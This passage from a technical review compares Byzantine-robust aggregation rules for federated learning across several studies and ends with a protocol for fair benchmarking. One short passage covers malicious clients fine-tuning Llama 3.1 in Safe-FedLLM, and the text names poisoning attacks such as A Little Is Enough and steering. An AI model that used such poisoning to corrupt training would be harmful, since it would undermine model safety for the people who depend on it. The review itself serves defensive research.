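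| Centered clipping | 80.0% | 77.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 69.8% | 78.5% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 63.1% |

Changing only the multiplier from −0.5 to −100 reverses the ranking of Krum and the trimmed mean. At −0.5, the trimmed mean wins by 19 points, because the Byzantine vectors are identical and close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select them. At −100, Krum wins by 11 points because it ignores the distant Byzantine vectors, while the trimmed mean discards five honest values at the other end of each coordinate and so returns a biased average. The plain average beats both rules at −0.5, since the attack shortens it to 62.5% of its proper length but doesn't change its direction.

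ClippedClustering is the researchers' own proposal. It takes three steps:

1. Shorten every update whose norm exceeds the median norm of all updates received so far.
2. Split the updates into two groups by direction, using the angles between them.
3. Average the larger group.

If both attackers in the seven-number example send −10 in the first round, the threshold is 1.3 and the attackers form the smaller group. The rule returns 1.08, an error of 0.06.

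ClippedClustering has the highest accuracy in four of the six attack columns, but the coordinate-wise median has the highest worst-case accuracy, 65.0% against 63.1%. The winner therefore depends on how one summarises the table. The 1.9-point difference in worst-case accuracy is also too small to trust without the spread between runs, which the paper doesn't report.

The A Little Is Enough attack has little effect when clients take 50 local steps, but with one gradient per round it reduced accuracy to 10% under ClippedClustering, Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. The same clustering rule without clipping reached 77.5%. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that when data is split randomly among clients, updates after many local steps point in almost the same direction, whereas single gradients often differ in direction, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

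With uneven data and federated averaging, no rule's worst-case accuracy was above 24.3%. With uneven data and single gradients, Krum and the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10% accuracy even without an attacker, while the plain average reached 81.2%.

The table also understates ClippedClustering's worst case, because none of the attacks in it targets that rule. The researchers designed an attack that does, keeping the malicious updates inside the larger group while turning them as far as possible from the honest direction. With single gradients and random shares of the data, the rule withstood 15% attackers, but above 25% the loss fluctuated or rose. With uneven data, training diverged at 15%. In one MNIST run, the loss rose above 100,000 while accuracy stayed at 92%, so a successful attack can go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured.

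### Local steps and momentum in Blades

In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) ran about 1,500 trials with their benchmark software. They used 60 clients for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and 30 for a dataset of phone motion-sensor readings in which each volunteer is a client. Up to 40% of the clients were malicious. They tested ClippedClustering, the trimmed mean, both medians and two newer rules, DnC and SignGuard. DnC removes updates that stand out along the directions of greatest variation, and SignGuard compares the proportions of positive and negative values in each update.

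The three newer rules did better overall than the medians and the trimmed mean, but which attacks worked depended on the number of local steps. On Fashion-MNIST, when clients sent single gradients, 30% of them could flip the signs of their gradients with little effect on any rule. With 20 local steps, sign flipping by 15% of clients was enough to break four of the six rules, and DnC failed with only 5%. The A Little Is Enough attack, by contrast, did more harm with single gradients. In the papers that introduced them, DnC and SignGuard were tested only with single gradients, so the weakness to sign flipping did not show up.

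Momentum also changed the ranking. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when 20% of the clients used A Little Is Enough.

| Rule | No momentum | Server momentum | Worker momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 73.5% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| ClippedClustering | 73.2% | 41.5% | 83.1% |
| DnC | 68.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |

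Without momentum, ClippedClustering beats DnC, but with either kind of momentum it does worse. The plain average beats every robust rule in the table, and it also led in five of the six tests with fewer attackers. This attack sends vectors that lie within the honest spread, so the average moves only a fifth of the way towards them. Large, crude vectors would ruin the average, but anyone who tested only this attack would conclude that the server needs no defence.

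*Blades* also reports that centered clipping and bucketing did worse than the other rules, but omits the detailed results. Centered clipping's performance depends on its radius, so without knowing how the researchers chose it, readers can't tell whether the rule or the radius caused the poor result.

### An attack on one rule can hurt another more

*SpectralKrum* compares nine rules on CIFAR-10 with a small network of about 10,000 parameters. In each round, the server draws ten of 100 clients, and two of the ten are Byzantine. Each client may hold data from only a few classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds of training, which is lower than final accuracy and falls further when learning is slow. "Steering" is an attack designed to evade rules such as DnC that look for unusual directions.

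| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Steering | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 47.5% |
| DnC | 51.6% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 47.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% | 39.0% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 37.3% | 40.8% | 33.8% |
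| Krum | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

The geometric median had the highest accuracy under five of the six attacks. The sixth, steering, lowered its accuracy by 18 points but hardly affected DnC. Anyone who tested the geometric median only against attacks designed for medians would have missed its worst result.

Krum's accuracy stayed between 26% and 28% in every column, including the one without attackers. It was low because Krum copies a single client's update in each round, and that client's data may include only two or three kinds of image. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, nearly doubled Krum's accuracy.

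The SpectralKrum rule finds the main directions of the last 50 aggregated updates, applies Krum's scores to the new updates within those directions, and discards selected updates that lie too far outside them. It did not have the highest accuracy under any attack. Its description conflicts with its default settings. After trimming, 40 past updates remain, which can span at most 40 directions, but the method requires 50. According to the paper, the server uses the coordinate-wise median when there are too few directions, so with these settings it would do so in every round. The reported results differ from the median's, so the code must do something else.

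The comparison has other gaps. It leaves out the plain average, and Bulyan needs at least 11 vectors to tolerate two attackers. SpectralKrum also scored five points higher under sign flipping than without an attack, possibly by chance. Since the table gives no spread, differences of a few points mean little.

### Small hospital networks and larger models

Many benchmarks divide one dataset into 20 to 100 equal clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used three medical datasets that were already divided into four or six hospitals or regions, and trained 54,214 models. All the models were small, such as logistic regression for heart disease and a linear classifier on fixed image features for skin lesions.

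A setup with four hospitals and one attacker does not meet the conditions for Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan, and it makes the trimmed mean identical to the coordinate-wise median. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found the same two problems with four clients. If a table ranks the trimmed mean above the median in such a setting, the difference is noise.

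Weighting clients by their number of samples can also let one client control the result. One centre holds 53.4% of the skin images, so it alone determines the weighted median and the weighted geometric median, even when everyone is honest. If that centre attacks, both rules fail, and so does weighted centered clipping.

Malkani also separated two kinds of loss that other studies combine. When a hospital attacks, both its malicious updates and the absence of its honest data harm the model. He therefore compared each attacked run with one that left the hospital out and used the same random batches for the other hospitals. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data were missing and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. In an ordinary comparison, the whole drop would look like a failure of the rules. The weighted rules that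 collapsed lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack itself.

Evidence on large models is thin. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on ten clients, three of them malicious. The clients used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. The table gives a rule-based safety score, where higher is safer, for two mixtures of data.

| Rule | BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails and WildChat |
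|---|---|---|
| Average | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |

Multi-Krum is best on one mixture and worst on the other. The test is weak evidence about the rule, however, because the server draws only three clients per round. That is too few for Krum's original score to count any neighbours when f = 1. Attackers also outnumber honest clients in about 18% of rounds.

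*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) tested Krum and both medians on a language model and on MNIST with uneven data. The choice of optimiser mattered far more than the choice of rule. In the bit-flipping test on MNIST, all three rules reached 86.0% to 86.1% accuracy with the paper's own optimiser, Byz-NSGDM, compared with 76.5% to 78.8% with the baseline. On the language model, their perplexities (a measure of prediction error) with Byz-NSGDM were 10.2 to 10.3.

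### What the server is told, and how it is tuned

Many rules take f as an input, and studies usually supply the true value. In the 2023 comparison by Li, Ngai and Voigt, the trimmed mean's accuracy without attackers matched the plain average's to two decimals in all four MNIST settings, probably because the server was given the true value, zero, and trimmed nothing. A real server would have to keep trimming, so these results don't show how much accuracy trimming loses when there are no attackers. Malkani instead kept each defence on in the runs without attackers.

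A study can also give the server only an upper limit on f. Wang and colleagues tested their truncated-quadratic rule this way and found that it stayed robust when the server assumed about half the clients were Byzantine.

Tuning the rules fairly is difficult. If researchers pick each rule's learning rate after seeing its accuracy under an attack, they use information that a real server lacks. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) chose learning rates without attackers and reused them under attack. This works for learning rates, but tuning a defence's own parameters this way can make it ineffective. For centered clipping, a search without attackers may favour a radius so large that the rule never clips anything. It is better to tune the rules on one set of attacks and test them on others.

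Batch size affects some rules more than others. When Li, Ngai and Voigt raised it from 64 to 2,500 images under the A Little Is Enough attack, several rules improved, but only ClippedClustering reached acceptable accuracy. A batch of 2,500 was each client's whole dataset, so the remaining differences between honest clients' updates came from which images each client held.

If clients are sampled, a round can by chance include an unusually large share of Byzantine clients, which skews the comparison. Both studies by Li, Ngai and colleagues avoided this by having every client take part in every round. This isolates the effect of the aggregation rule but makes the test conditions easier than those in most federated systems.

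### Running costs

In theory, Krum's work grows with n²d and the plain average's with nd, but at small sizes measured times depend mostly on the code. *SpectralKrum* gives these averages per round for ten clients and about 10,000 parameters:

| Rule | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Krum | 7 |
| Multi-Krum | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 29 |
| Geometric median | 76 |
| DnC | 167 |
| Bulyan | 402 |
| Trimmed mean | 406 |
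| SpectralKrum | 1,312 |

The trimmed mean took 14 times as long as the coordinate-wise median, although both can be computed by sorting the same lists. Krum was the fastest, even though in theory it needs more operations than the median. These figures are therefore a poor guide to larger systems, and the overheads that Damaskinos and colleagues measured for Multi-Krum and Bulyan on a much larger model are more useful.

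In *Blades*, a simulated round took 1.4 seconds with 16 clients and 34.5 seconds with 512 on the same hardware. Those times cover the whole round, including the clients' training, rather than the aggregation rule alone. With 480 clients, adding a second graphics processor cut the time per round from 82.5 to 49.5 seconds.

Neither study reports memory use, but the minimum is easy to estimate. To compute an average, the server can add updates as they arrive and store only their sum, whereas Krum and the medians need all n vectors. For the image classifier from earlier sections, 25 updates take up 166 megabytes. Ten full updates of an 8-billion-parameter model would need 320 gigabytes at four bytes per value. The server can keep them on disk and process them in blocks, even for Krum, because squared distances can be summed block by block. LoRA avoids most of this storage by making the updates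 much smaller.

### A fair protocol

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Check that n and f meet each rule's conditions, and that no two rules have become the same.
2. Give every rule the same number of training runs for tuning, on validation data and with attacks that the final test does not use. Keep the number of gradients per worker equal.
3. Give each rule the same information about f, and keep the defence on when there are no attackers.
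4. Include the plain average in every test, with and without an attack.
5. Use several known attacks, plus one fitted to each rule, and run all of them against all the rules. Report the lowest accuracy as well as the individual results.
6. Raise f to each rule's claimed limit. With 20 workers, this is four for Bulyan, eight for Krum and nine for the medians.
7. Repeat the test with random and uneven data, and with one and many local steps.
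8. Use several random seeds and report the spread.

Reporting the variation across random seeds matters because small differences in accuracy can be due to chance. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* reports one baseline accuracy of 76.5% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three seeds.

Leaving out awkward results also distorts a comparison. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) excluded Krum because it was too unstable, although readers would want to see that instability measured. The study did include the plain average, so its results show that the geometric median did worse than the average on MNIST when nearly half the clients attacked, at 70.9% against 81.2%.

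A fair comparison also needs attacks that have an effect. With four or six clients and one attacker, the usual formula for the A Little Is Enough attack gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the average. Malkani excluded these runs and added a version of the attack with a fixed shift.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that makes much of this protocol easy to run. It includes Multi-Krum, both medians, the trimmed mean, centered clipping and several other rules, along with bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing and adaptive robust clipping. It can also tune two of its attacks to a given rule by searching in each round for the strength that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest average, though it optimizes only one round at a time.

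For each f and each level of difference between clients' data, ByzFL records the highest test accuracy reached under each attack and reports the lowest of these. Taking the highest accuracy is too generous, because a model that peaks early and then collapses still scores well. The final accuracy, or the accuracy of a model chosen on validation data, would be fairer. ByzFL's sample configuration uses three seeds, ten honest clients and one to four attackers, and selects 60% of clients per round. With four attackers there are 14 clients. If the server drew eight of them at random, it would select all four attackers in 7% of rounds, and they would make up half the group.

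*SoK* (2025) covers more than 32 attacks and defences and tests data poisoning together with direct manipulation of updates, which earlier work usually studied separately.

The next table shows how far the four main comparisons follow the protocol.

| Study | Tuning | Attacks fitted to a rule | Without attackers | Byzantine clients | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ngai and Voigt | Shared learning rates | ClippedClustering only | Yes, but trimming apparently off | 5 of 20, varied in some tests | No spread reported |
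| *Blades* | Shared learning rates | SignGuard only | Yes | 0% to 40% | Spread given for momentum tests |
| *SpectralKrum* | Shared learning rate | Rules based on main directions | Yes, but no plain average | Up to 3 of 10 | Several seeds, no spread |
| Malkani | Shared learning rate per dataset, clipping radius tuned | None | Yes, defence on | 1 or 2 of 4 or 6 | Up to 20 seeds |

None of the four papers tailors an attack to every rule it tests. The lowest accuracy reported for each rule is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against an attacker who knows which rule the server uses.
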